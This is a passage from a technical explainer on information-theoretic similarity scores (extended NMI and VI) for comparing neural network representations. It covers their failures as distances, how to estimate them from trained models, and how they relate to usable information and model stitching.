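The substitution also makes the scores usable in continuous latent spaces. The entropy of a continuous variable depends on the variable's units and can be negative, so it is a poor denominator. Mutual information does not depend on those units and is never negative. The two spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and one can be continuous while the other is a set of labels.

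### Writing the scores as information about the input

Computing I(U;V) directly requires the joint distribution of two latent spaces. Murphy and colleagues avoid this by rewriting every term as information about the input. Suppose someone sees U first and V afterwards. Together the two draws give

I(X;U,V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V|U),

where the last term is what V adds once U is known. Since the noise in the two encoders is independent, U and V are related only through the input. What V adds is therefore everything it carries about the input, minus what it repeats from U: I(X;V|U) = I(X;V) − I(U;V). Substituting this and rearranging gives

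I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V).

The same argument for two draws from one encoder gives I(U;U′) = 2I(X;U) − I(X;U,U′). With these substitutions, the single-draw terms in VI cancel:

VI(U,V) = [I(X;U,V) − I(X;U,U′)] + [I(X;U,V) − I(X;V,V′)].

VI thus compares one reading of an input from each encoder with two readings from the same encoder. It is large when the first pair identifies the input much better than the second. NMI does not simplify in this way, but it can be computed from the same kinds of term.

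The identity holds for the ring clustering. Half the time, two draws from V give different clusters, which together identify the input and provide 2 bits. The rest of the time, they give the same cluster, which leaves two candidate inputs and provides 1 bit. The average, I(X;V,V′), is 1.5 bits, so I(V;V′) = 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits, as before.

The rewriting is useful because a VAE's encoder gives a formula for p(u|x), so the mutual information between the input and a latent space is easier to estimate than the mutual information between two latent spaces.

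### The failed triangle inequality

The original VI is a metric, but the extended one is not. Murphy and colleagues prove this with the ring clustering and the two hard partitions in the table. U and W carry 1 bit each and share nothing, so VI(U,W) is 2 bits. V shares 0.5 bits with each of them. A draw from cluster 2, for example, must have come from a or b, which settles the group in U but leaves the group in W open. This gives

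VI(U,V) = 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 bits,

and VI(V,W) is the same. The route from U to W through V has a total length of 1 bit, half the direct distance.

Written out for any three clusterings, the triangle inequality requires that

I(U;V) + I(V;W) ≤ I(V;V′) + I(U;W).

If V is a hard partition, I(V;V′) equals H(V) and the condition always holds. U and W together cannot contain more information about V than H(V), so if I(U;V) and I(V;W) add up to more than H(V), U and W must overlap by at least the excess. If V is soft, I(V;V′) can be much smaller than H(V), and the condition can fail. The ring clustering, for example, shares 0.5 bits with U and another 0.5 with W, but only 0.5 with its own copy.

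The extended VI has the form of a squared distance, since for two vectors |u − v|² = u·u + v·v − 2u·v. Squared distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality even on a straight line, where the squares of two steps of length 1 add up to 2 but the square of the whole distance is 4. Taking square roots restores the triangle inequality in the ring example, though not for every set of encoders. In the ring example, each leg becomes 0.71 and the direct distance becomes 1.41, so V lies halfway between U and W.

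The triangle inequality matters more for methods that rely on it, such as nearest-neighbour searches that use it to rule out distant items without comparing them, than for a researcher who only averages VI over pairs of models and does not need it.

*A Distributional Approach for Soft Clustering Comparison and Evaluation* (Campagner, Ciucci and Denœux, 2022) interprets a soft clustering as uncertainty about a hidden hard one. The ring clustering then stands for 16 equally likely assignments, since each of the four inputs goes to one of its two clusters. For fuzzy clusterings, the paper can then take the average distance between a hard partition drawn from one clustering and a hard partition drawn from the other. This average satisfies the triangle inequality, but the distance from a soft clustering to itself is no longer zero. If the distance between two hard partitions is the share of pairs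 of items on which they disagree, the ring clustering is 0.25 away from itself.

Their later paper, *A General Framework for Evaluating and Comparing Soft Clusterings* (2023), avoids both defects by using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution over hard partitions into the other with the least total movement of probability. The result is a true metric for fuzzy clusterings, but it is generally intractable to compute because the number of possible hard partitions grows exponentially with the number of items. The extended VI is less well behaved as a distance, but computing it does not require listing those partitions.

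### An NMI of 1 between different representations

If two hard partitions have an NMI of 1 when normalised by the geometric mean, they are identical apart from the names of their groups. A short calculation shows that this does not hold for the extended NMI.

Let U be the full labelling of four equally likely items, which carries 2 bits. Let V show the item with probability p and a blank otherwise. A blank gives no information, so I(U;V) = 2p bits. Two draws from V have something in common only when both show the item, which happens with probability p², so I(V;V′) = 2p² bits. Then

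NMI = 2p / √(2 × 2p²) = 1

for every p above zero. VI does register the difference, since it is 2 + 2p² − 4p = 2(1 − p)² bits. At p = 0.1, V transmits a tenth of what U does, and VI is 1.62 bits while NMI is still 1.

This result is defensible. NMI has the same form as a cosine, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors. V carries the same kind of information as U but less often, much as a short vector can point the same way as a long one. The score may therefore suit a researcher who wants to know what an encoder distinguishes, as long as nobody reads it as the fraction of information the two representations share.

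A score above 1 is harder to defend. Suppose there are 100 equally likely items and V keeps the item with probability 0.1. Otherwise, it replaces the item with one drawn at random from all 100. The output then matches the input with probability 0.1 + 0.9/100 = 0.109, and each of the 99 wrong items appears with probability 0.009. This gives

I(U;V) = 0.109 log₂ 10.9 + 0.891 log₂ 0.9 = 0.240 bits.

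Two draws for the same input both keep it only 1% of the time, so they match with probability 0.01 + 0.99/100 = 0.0199. Therefore

I(V;V′) = 0.0199 log₂ 1.99 + 0.9801 log₂ 0.99 = 0.0055 bits.

The full labelling has an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so NMI is 0.240/√(6.64 × 0.0055) = 1.25. The table compares this code with several that use blanks, each scored against the full labelling.

| Items | Chance of keeping the item | Otherwise | I(X;V), bits | I(V;V′), bits | NMI | VI, bits |
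|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | blank | 1.80 | 1.62 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.5 | blank | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.1 | blank | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.1 | blank | 0.66 | 0.066 | 1 | 5.38 |
| 100 | 0.1 | random item | 0.24 | 0.0055 | 1.25 | 6.17 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the noise is recognisable. With blanks, anyone who receives an item knows that it is genuine, so the 1% of cases in which both draws show the item still provide 6.64 bits each. With random replacements, a genuine item looks the same as a replacement. Two draws match about 2% of the time, instead of the 1% expected by chance, which provides very little information. The denominator of NMI therefore shrinks much faster than the numerator.

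The excess can be large. If each of 10,000 items is kept with probability 0.001 and otherwise replaced at random, NMI is about 7.6, although the code transmits only 0.002 bits.

Murphy and colleagues warn that NMI becomes unreliable when a latent space carries little information, because dividing by a small, uncertain number produces large errors. The examples here give a separate reason for caution, since their probabilities are exact, so better estimates would not change the scores. An NMI near or above 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much information each representation transmits, and VI is a useful check.

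### When VI is negative

VI cannot be negative if at least one side is a hard partition, such as a set of human categories that gives each item exactly one label. This follows from the same limit that preserves the triangle inequality. Two draws from a noisy encoder V together provide at most H(U) of information about a hard partition U, so 2I(U;V) ≤ H(U) + I(V;V′), which is equivalent to VI ≥ 0. VI is zero only if two draws from V always determine the group in U and share no other information.

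Two noisy encoders can have a negative VI. Kireeva and Mourrat (2023), in *Breakdown of a concavity property of mutual information for non-Gaussian channels*, came across the problem while studying how much information a network contains about its hidden communities. They asked whether one reading through each of two noisy channels always gives at least as much information, on average, as two readings through the same channel. By the rewritten formula, this is equivalent to asking whether VI can be negative.

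Their simplest counterexample has an input that is equally likely to be dark or light. One encoder signals half the time when the input is dark and never when it is light. The other does the same with dark and light swapped. Any signal identifies the input, so uncertainty remains only when every reading is silent. If each encoder is read once and both are silent, dark and light remain equally likely. If one encoder is read twice and is silent both times, the odds are four to one in favour of the input it never signals. Two readings from one encoder therefore give 0.549 bits of information about the input on average, compared with 0.5 bits for one reading from each.

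Kireeva and Mourrat calculate that the two encoders share 0.0849 nats with each other, but that each shares only 0.0511 nats with its own copy. The extended NMI is therefore 1.66 and the extended VI is −0.098 bits, so two different encoders count as more alike than two identical ones. Kireeva and Mourrat also found numerically that, among pairs of encoders that mirror each other in this way, the inequality fails over large ranges of signal probabilities, and probably whenever the two inputs' probabilities differ.

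They also prove that VI is never negative between two *Gaussian channels*, which add bell-curve noise of a fixed spread to some function of the input. A standard VAE encoder is close to being a Gaussian channel, but its standard deviation σ varies with the input, so the proof does not cover it.

The result also doesn't set an upper limit on NMI. Suppose each of n equally likely items has its own axis in the latent space, at distance 1 from the origin. U adds almost no noise, while V adds noise with a large variance, 1/t, along every axis. For small t, V carries about t(n − 1)/(2n) nats about the input, and two draws from V share about t²(n − 1)/(2n²) nats. The factors of t cancel in NMI, which approaches √((n − 1)/(2 ln n)), or about 3.3 for 100 items.

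### Why the geometry breaks down

If mutual information behaved like an inner product, NMI would be a cosine and could not exceed 1. VI would be a squared distance, so it could not be negative, and its square root would satisfy the triangle inequality. These properties would follow if the table of shared information between encoders, with each I(U;U′) on the diagonal, were always *positive semidefinite*. This means that, whatever positive or negative weights the encoders are given, multiplying each entry by the weights of its two encoders and adding the results never gives a negative total. Tables of inner products have this property, but the dark-and-light example violates it with two encoders.

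The problem can also arise without noise. *Mutual information matrices are not always positive semi-definite* (2013) considers matrices with ordinary entropies on the diagonal, as in the original scores. It shows that they are positive semi-definite for any three variables but can fail to be for four. The original NMI still cannot exceed 1 because mutual information cannot exceed either entropy, but mutual information can exceed I(U;U′).

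*A Global Characterization of f-Divergences Yielding PSD Mutual-Information Matrices* (Robertson, 2026) identifies which measures of dependence avoid the problem. Each measure it considers averages some function of t, the ratio between the actual probability of a pair of values and the probability it would have if the variables were independent. The table is guaranteed to be positive semidefinite exactly when this function, ignoring a linear term that has no effect, is a sum of powers of (t − 1), from the square upwards, with no negative coefficients. The χ² measure, which uses (t − 1)², meets this condition. Shannon's mutual information uses t ln t, whose cubic term in (t − 1) has a coefficient of −1/6, so its table can fail to be positive semidefinite.

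A version of NMI built on χ² would therefore never exceed 1. The code with 100 items and random replacements would score exactly 1, as would the pair of dark and light encoders, so a perfect score would still not prove that two representations are the same. The χ² measure is also not in bits, and for a hard partition it equals the number of groups minus one, whatever their sizes. It lacks the rule for adding up information from successive readings, so the terms could no longer be rewritten as information about the input.

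## Estimating the scores from a trained model

Comparing two encoders U and V requires five quantities: I(X;U) and I(X;V) for single draws, and I(X;U,V), I(X;U,U′) and I(X;V,V′) for pairs of draws. Murphy and colleagues estimate all five from the encoders' posteriors, using two methods. Monte Carlo estimation averages over random draws and becomes more precise the longer it runs. Fingerprinting measures how much the posteriors of a sample of inputs overlap, which is much faster but less accurate.

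### Monte Carlo estimation

The Monte Carlo procedure for I(X;U) has four steps:

1. Draw an input x at random from the dataset.
2. Draw a point u from the posterior of x.
3. Divide the density of that posterior at u by the average density at u of all the posteriors in the dataset, and take the logarithm.
4. Repeat this N times and average the results.

For a dataset of L inputs, this gives

I(X;U) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log₂ [p(uₙ|xₙ) / p(uₙ)], where p(u) = (1/L) Σⱼ p(u|xⱼ).

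For example, two equally likely inputs, a and b, could have posteriors that are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 and 2. A draw of u = 0.5 from a's posterior is more typical of a than of b. Its density under a's posterior is 1.46 times the average of its densities under the two posteriors, so it contributes log₂ 1.46 = 0.55 bits. A draw of 1.5 from the same posterior is more typical of b and contributes −0.89 bits. Over many draws, the average contribution converges to 0.486 bits.

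For a pair of encoders, the researcher draws u and v separately for the same input and multiplies their densities given that input. The researcher then computes the same product, with the same u and v, for every other input in the average. For I(X;U,U′), both draws come from the same posterior.

The formula in the main text of the paper omits the factor 1/L. Using it as written gives an estimate that is too low by log₂ L. For cars3d, which has almost 18,000 images, the error is about 14 bits, the entire entropy of the dataset.

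Murphy and colleagues used 200,000 draws for most datasets, and 60,000 for dSprites and for CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √N, was about 0.01 bits or less. Most of the computation goes into averaging over the dataset. With 200,000 draws and 18,000 images, one term requires calculating 3.6 billion densities, and the terms that combine two encoders must be recalculated for each pair of encoders.

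Averaging over only part of the dataset saves time. In tests on three models that transmitted intermediate amounts of information, using half the dataset changed the estimates little, but using a tenth or less produced larger errors. For the dSprites model, however, 3% of the images gave nearly the same answer, which Murphy and colleagues suggest may be because dSprites is so regular. If a partial average leaves out the posterior that produced u, the average density can be far too low and the estimate too high. If it always includes that posterior, the ratio of the posterior's density to the average cannot exceed the number of inputs averaged, which caps the estimate and can make it too low.

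### Fingerprints

The fingerprint method replaces random draws with the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, a measure of the overlap between two probability distributions:

BC(p,q) = ∫ √(p(u) q(u)) du.

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap at all. For one channel with bell-curve posteriors, it has the closed form

BC = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

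The fingerprint is the matrix of coefficients BCᵢⱼ between the posteriors of N sampled inputs. For 1,000 inputs, it contains about half a million distinct pairs. If a latent space has several channels with independent noise, the coefficient for each pair is the product of the coefficients for the individual channels.

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, derived a lower bound that turns these overlaps into information. When the N inputs are equally likely, the bound becomes

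I(X;U) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [(1/N) Σⱼ BCᵢⱼ].

The inner sum is the average overlap between input i and the whole sample, including itself. If input i overlaps with no other input, the average is 1/N and the input contributes log₂ N bits. If all posteriors coincide, the average is 1 and the contribution is zero. The appendix of the paper by Murphy and colleagues has the correct formula, but the main text omits the minus sign, so the right-hand side there would be zero or negative for every encoder.

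The proof starts by splitting the ratio from the Monte Carlo formula in two. Let m(u) be the average of √p(u|xⱼ) over the sample. Then

p(u|xᵢ) / p(u) = [√p(u|xᵢ) · m(u) / p(u)] × [√p(u|xᵢ) / m(u)].

Information is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is the sum of the average logarithms of the two brackets. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. Applying this to the reciprocal of each bracket shows that the average logarithm of the left bracket is at least zero and that of the right bracket is at least the bound.

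For inputs a and b, the overlap is exp(−½) = 0.607. Each input's average overlap is (1 + 0.607)/2 = 0.803, so the lower bound is −log₂ 0.803 = 0.316 bits, about two-thirds of the true 0.486. Kolchinsky and Tracey also derived an upper bound, which replaces each overlap with exp(−KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two posteriors. The table shows both bounds for three distances between a and b.

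| Distance between centres | Overlap | Lower bound, bits | True information, bits | Upper bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.882 | 0.087 | 0.161 | 0.316 |
| 2 | 0.607 | 0.316 | 0.486 | 0.817 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.817 | 0.913 | 1.000 |

The lower bound is furthest from the true value at the intermediate distance. Kolchinsky and Tracey found the same pattern in simulations with 100 Gaussians in ten dimensions. They prove that the bounds meet when the distributions form groups that are far apart, with identical distributions within each group. In the extreme case of a hard partition, every overlap is 0 or 1, and the fingerprint gives the entropy exactly.

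### Combining two fingerprints

The fingerprint of a pair of encoders requires no new integration. Because the two encoders add noise independently, the density of a pair of draws is p(u|x) p(v|x). The square root of a product is the product of the square roots, and the double integral then separates:

BCᵢⱼ(U,V) = ∫ √(p(u|xᵢ) p(u|xⱼ)) du × ∫ √(p(v|xᵢ) p(v|xⱼ)) dv = BCᵢⱼ(U) × BCᵢⱼ(V).

To compare two channels, a researcher multiplies their fingerprint matrices element by element. For two draws from the same encoder, this means squaring each entry. Once the fingerprints are saved to disk, every comparison uses only these matrices, so researchers do not have to load the models again. This matters for large ensembles because 50 models with ten channels each have almost 125,000 channel pairs. In a small controlled test, the fingerprint method was about 100 times faster than Monte Carlo.

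Writing A and B for the two fingerprints and substituting the bound into the formula for VI gives

VI ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ²)(Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ²) / (Σⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ)²].

The fraction is 1 divided by the squared cosine of the angle between row i of A and row i of B. The fingerprint version of VI therefore measures how differently the two encoders place each input relative to the rest of the sample. It is never negative, because a squared cosine cannot exceed 1. The exact VI between two noisy encoders can be negative.

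Different encoders can also have identical fingerprints. The two mirrored encoders in Kireeva and Mourrat's example both have an overlap of √½ ≈ 0.71 between dark and light, so the method gives an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0. The exact NMI is 1.66 and the exact VI is −0.098 bits.

### Scores built from bounds are not bounds

NMI and VI both subtract one information term from another. If each term is a lower bound, the difference can be too high or too low. Both errors appear when the encoder for a and b is compared with a label that identifies the input. The label carries exactly 1 bit, so only the encoder's terms are approximate.

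| Quantity | Fingerprint | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;U), bits | 0.316 | 0.486 |
| I(X;U,U′), bits | 0.548 | 0.721 |
| I(U;U′), bits | 0.084 | 0.250 |
| NMI with the label | 1.09 | 0.97 |
| VI from the label, bits | 0.45 | 0.28 |

The fingerprint recovers two-thirds of the information that one draw carries about the input, but only a third of what two draws share. The denominator of NMI therefore shrinks more than the numerator, and NMI rises above 1. VI is also too high, so NMI makes the encoder look closer to the label than it is, while VI makes it look further away.

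The errors cancel completely when an encoder is compared with its own copy, because all the terms come from the same matrix. They should partly cancel when the two channels being compared have similar amounts of noise. They do not cancel in comparisons with human labels, because the fingerprint is exact for the label but too low for the encoder.

### Saturation

Every posterior overlaps completely with itself, so the average overlap in a row of the fingerprint is at least 1/N and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, or 9.97 bits for 1,000 inputs. Murphy and colleagues found 1,000 inputs sufficient for single channels, which usually transmit a few bits, but warn that larger amounts of information may require larger samples.

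The terms for pairs of draws are the first to reach the fingerprint's limit of 9.97 bits. Suppose two latent spaces transmit 6 bits each and share nothing, so together they transmit 12 bits. Even if the fingerprint estimate for each space were perfect, the estimate of I(U;V) would be at least 6 + 6 − 9.97 = 2.03 bits, when the true value is 0. If both spaces separate every sampled input, their fingerprints have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the NMI computed from them is 1 regardless of what else the spaces have in common. Murphy and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo to compare full ten-dimensional latent spaces.

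Monte Carlo with the full average also has a maximum, log₂ L, but this is the true entropy of the dataset.

### Error bars

NMI becomes unstable when a representation transmits little information. For example, when the centres of inputs a and b are only one standard deviation apart, one draw carries 0.161 bits but two draws share only 0.031. If each Monte Carlo term has a standard error of 0.01 bits and the errors are independent, then I(U;U′) = 2I(X;U) − I(X;U,U′) has a standard error of √(4 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.022 bits. That is about 70% of I(U;U′), and NMI divides by the square root of I(U;U′). Sampling error could even make the estimate of I(U;U′) negative, which would leave NMI undefined. VI has no denominator, so the same errors change it by only a few hundredths of a bit.

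The error formula for VI has a problem of its own. VI is 2I(X;U,V) − I(X;U,U′) − I(X;V,V′), and the reviewed version of the paper by Murphy and colleagues gives its standard error as

√(4Δ²(U,V) − Δ²(U,U′) − Δ²(V,V′)),

where each Δ is the standard error of the corresponding term. When independent quantities are subtracted, their variances add, so both minus signs should be plus signs. If the three errors are equal, the printed formula gives 1.41Δ, while the correct one gives 2.45Δ. Error bars computed as printed would therefore be too small by a factor of about 1.7. If the terms shared random draws, their errors could partly cancel, but the formula would then need covariances and simple subtraction would still be wrong.

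When Δ is around 0.01 bits, the correction raises the error on a single VI from about 0.014 to 0.024 bits. The increase is too small to affect a conclusion based on differences of whole bits, but it could matter for small differences between ensembles.

The error bars also leave out the variation between models. For each ensemble of five models, Murphy and colleagues average the ten pairwise scores, giving more weight to those with smaller errors. They calculate the error of this average from the Monte Carlo errors alone. Ten pairs with VIs ranging from 1 to 5 bits would get the same error bar as ten pairs that all had a VI of 3 bits, if their Monte Carlo errors were equal. A narrow bar means that the average is precise for these five models, but another five might give a different average.

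### When only samples are available

Estimation is much harder without a formula for the posteriors. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a limit on any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N sampled pairs and is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. With 50 or more samples, such a method returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time, however large the true value is. For 200,000 samples, this is about 42 bits. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

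A simpler result in the same paper shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a researcher knows a distribution p exactly but knows q only from N samples, and wants a guaranteed lower bound on the KL divergence from p to q. (Mutual information is the special case in which p is the joint distribution of two variables and q is the product of their marginals.) Let m be a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The divergence from p to m is at most ln N. But N samples from m have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from p, in which case they look exactly like samples from q. A method whose lower bound holds reliably for m therefore cannot reliably return more than ln N for q either.

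Murphy and colleagues cite this work as a reason for caution about larger latent spaces. The theorem does not undermine their Monte Carlo estimates for a fixed dataset, because they know every posterior and can average over all of them. It matters for estimating how much an encoder transmits about all possible photographs, of which the dataset is only a sample.

Estimates can be larger if they don't have to be lower bounds. McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average prediction error (in nats) from the first's. As with the fingerprint scores, the result is a difference between two bounds, so it is not a bound. On artificial data with 128 dimensions and a true value of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while one of the usual lower-bound methods could not exceed 4.85 nats, the logarithm of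 its batch size. However, McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings using the true value, which is unknown in practice.

More recently, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, studied when estimates from samples are reliable. Their estimators train a neural network to distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits of information through a set of hidden variables. With ten hidden variables, 256 pairs were enough for a nearly correct estimate. With 100, the estimator recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 pairs, and with 500 the estimate remained far too low. Accuracy therefore depended much more on the number of hidden variables linking the vectors than on the number of dimensions in the data.

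Abdelaleem and colleagues also provide a test for unreliable estimates. A researcher splits the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, estimates the information in each part, and checks how the average changes as the parts get smaller. If the change is roughly linear, the researcher extends the line to an infinitely large dataset and reports the result with an error range. If the change is strongly curved, the researcher reports that the estimate failed. On 16,384 pairs of altered images of handwritten digits, in which the two images shared only the digit's identity, the procedure gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of about 3.3 bits. For small colour photographs, estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 pairs.

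A similar check would work for fingerprints. If the estimate keeps rising as the sample grows from 250 to 500 to 1,000 inputs, the sample is too small.

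## Why information content appeals to interpretability researchers, and what it leaves out

CKA needs only two tables of activations, whereas NMI and VI need a noisy encoder or a clustering step, and then careful estimation. Researchers accept the extra work mainly because information scores do not depend on how a network arranges what it has learned.

### Scores that do not depend on the encoding

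Two training runs can learn the same distinctions but store them in different coordinates. For hard partitions, renaming the groups only reorders the rows and columns of the contingency table, so the scores don't change. In a continuous latent space, both scores are computed from averages of log₂ [p(u|x)/p(u)]. A smooth, invertible map stretches or squeezes the space around each point, which multiplies both densities there by the same factor, so their ratio and the scores stay the same.

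Suppose one model stores the angle of a car as a number between −1 and 1, with a little noise, and a second model stores the cube of that noisy number. Either value determines the other, so NMI is 1 and VI is 0. Linear CKA, which for single numbers is the squared correlation, is only about 0.84 if the angles are evenly spread. If the second model took the cube first and then added noise, angles near zero would be hard to tell apart because their cubes are so close together. NMI and VI would then change, because they depend on distances, but only relative to the noise.

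The invariance also applies only to whatever the researcher is comparing, taken as a whole. Rotating a ten-dimensional latent space does not change the scores for the full space, but it mixes the channels, so the scores for single channels do change. This suits researchers who study disentanglement, because they want to know whether each channel carries the same information by itself in every run.

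### Comparing different kinds of representation

The scores can compare representations that differ in form, because every term is a number of bits about the same inputs. Some geometric methods are less flexible. Murphy and colleagues point out that stochastic shape metrics, which do account for the spread of posteriors, require both spaces to have the same number of dimensions.

Human labels can be treated as a hard partition, so a researcher can measure on the same scale how much information a channel shares with a label and how much it shares with a channel in another model.

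Most measures of disentanglement require a list of the true factors behind the data, such as the position, size and shape that generate each dSprites image, but ordinary photographs come with no such list. With NMI or VI, a researcher can instead compare the channels of repeated training runs and look for information that recurs. Earlier methods also looked for agreement between runs, on the reasoning that there are more ways to mix factors than to separate them, but they reduced each posterior to a single point. Agreement shows that training reliably produces a certain channel, though that channel may not correspond to anything a person would name.

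The generalised scores are also differentiable, so a researcher can use gradient descent to adjust a representation to make it more similar to others. Murphy and colleagues use this method to merge several weak models into one.

### Information that is present but hard to extract

Murphy and colleagues describe their scores as a direct measure of the information available to later networks, which is true only if there is no limit on how complex those networks can be.

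Suppose each image has a yes-or-no label and nine other yes-or-no properties, all independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Encoder A stores the ten answers as ten coordinates, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Encoder B stores the nine properties in the same way, but replaces the label with a coordinate that is 1 if an odd number of the ten answers are yes, and 0 otherwise. The label is then the *parity* of B's coordinates, meaning it is yes exactly when an odd number of them are 1.

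Both encoders sort the images into the same 1,024 groups, so NMI is 1 and VI is 0. Yet a single coordinate of A determines the label, while any nine coordinates of B give no information about it. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the coordinates into a probability, can predict the label perfectly from A. From B, it can do no better on average than to give each answer a probability of one half. Linear CKA between the encoders is 0.9, because nine of their ten coordinates match and the remaining coordinate of A is uncorrelated with that of B.

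Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure that captures this difference. They choose a set F of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and define the *usable information* that a representation U provides about a label Y as

I_F(U→Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y|U).

A predictor's surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct answer. H_F(Y|U) is the lowest average surprise a predictor in F can achieve with access to U, and H_F(Y) is the lowest without it. If F is the set of logistic regressions, the usable information about the label is 1 bit in A and 0 bits in B. If F contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, which is 1 bit in both.

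Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so it has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does. But its usable information for a realistic predictor is close to zero until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore increase usable information, but never mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is because processing only makes existing information easier to use. Xu and colleagues argue that representation learning works in the same way. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information about its label that any later layer could have, so mutual information cannot measure how the layers improve the representation.

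Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the set of predictors is simple enough, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee when only samples are available.

The gap between present and usable information is probably smaller in a β-VAE than in the parity example. Training a β-VAE penalises every transmitted bit, so it should tend to discard bits that the decoder cannot use. An ordinary classifier has no such penalty, and clustering its activations can also cause the opposite error, since a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) may find a label that the clusters miss.

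### Similarity depends on the predictor

Almudévar and Ortega base a general theory of similarity on usable information. They start with the ideal case, in which two representations are similar if neither adds any information about the input once the other is known:

I(X;V|U) = I(X;U|V) = 0.

For hard partitions, these two quantities are H(V|U) and H(U|V), which add up to VI, so the definition holds exactly when VI is 0. For noisy encoders, the definition would not count the ring clustering as similar to an independent copy of itself, because a second reading adds 0.5 bits to the first. The extended VI avoids this problem.

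Almudévar and Ortega then replace mutual information with usable information. For deterministic encoders and a simple Gaussian model of the errors, this gives R², the share of the variance in one representation that an allowed predictor can explain from the other. They compute it in both directions and keep the lower value. Allowing more predictors can only raise the score, so two representations may count as different when predictors can only rotate the space and as identical when they can also bend it. NMI and VI correspond to placing no limits on the predictor.

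They tested the theory on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, using 12,459 pairs of layers. In every pair, general linear maps gave the highest similarity, followed by rotations with uniform scaling and then by rotations alone. In fully connected networks, the R² for rotations with scaling accounted for 93.7% of the variation in CKA and 91.2% in RSA, but only 65.0% in SVCCA, an older score that first discards all but the strongest directions of variation. In practice, CKA is close to a measure of what a predictor could recover by rotating and rescaling, so choosing between CKA and NMI partly means choosing how much processing to allow.

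These results come only from supervised vision models. Almudévar and Ortega compared fully connected networks with each other and convolutional networks with each other, but did not test transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

### Model stitching

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another, freezes both parts, and trains a simple layer between them, usually a linear map. If the combined network is about as accurate as the one that supplied the last layers, the two networks count as compatible at that point.

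Almudévar and Ortega show that the extra loss caused by stitching equals the usable information about the label that the second network's representation provides and the first one's does not, given the predictors that the stitch allows. The extra loss can be zero in one direction and large in the other. For example, a layer can always be stitched into the next one through the network's own connection between them, but the reverse may fail because the later layer has discarded information. They therefore recommend stitching in both directions, and in their experiments the two results often differed.

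Stitching almost always succeeded when R² was high. It also often succeeded when R² was low, because it only has to preserve what matters for the label. Networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were also more compatible when they had to recognise 20 broad categories instead of all 100 classes. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also links stitching to geometry, using kernel alignment, a type of score that includes CKA, to bound the error after stitching.

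Almudévar and Ortega also claim that, with ideal final layers and unrestricted stitches, perfect stitching in both directions implies that two representations contain the same information about the label. But their proof shows only that both leave the same amount of uncertainty about it. Suppose two networks each reduce an image to a yes-or-no answer, and each is wrong about a random tenth of the images, independently of the other. Swapping their answers doesn't reduce accuracy, so stitching is perfect. If the label is evenly split, each answer provides 0.53 bits about it, but the second adds 0.21 bits to the first because the networks mostly make mistakes on different images.

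### Successful stitches between unrelated networks

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed even when the networks have learned entirely different things. They trained one network to classify greyscale digits and another to classify patches of plain colour, then trained a stitch that assigned each colour to a digit class. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits.

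They also replaced the first network with clusters of random numbers, one for each class, and stitched these into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network's normal accuracy on photographs was 76.1%. With the random clusters, accuracy was below 5% when they entered before the first or second block of layers, 96.6% before the third, and 100% after that. Smith and colleagues conclude that stitching works largely because the classes form well-separated clusters, whatever those clusters represent.

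In these tests, the stitch learned a new task, which is not how researchers normally use it. Smith and colleagues got a similar result in a more conventional test. They used coloured digits, each always on the same background colour, and successfully stitched a network that had learned to classify by colour into one that had learned to classify by shape.

Information scores could fail in the same way. In that dataset, colour and digit determine each other, so sorting the images by either one produces the same ten groups, with an NMI of 1 and a VI of 0. A researcher would need images that break this pairing to tell the two groupings apart.

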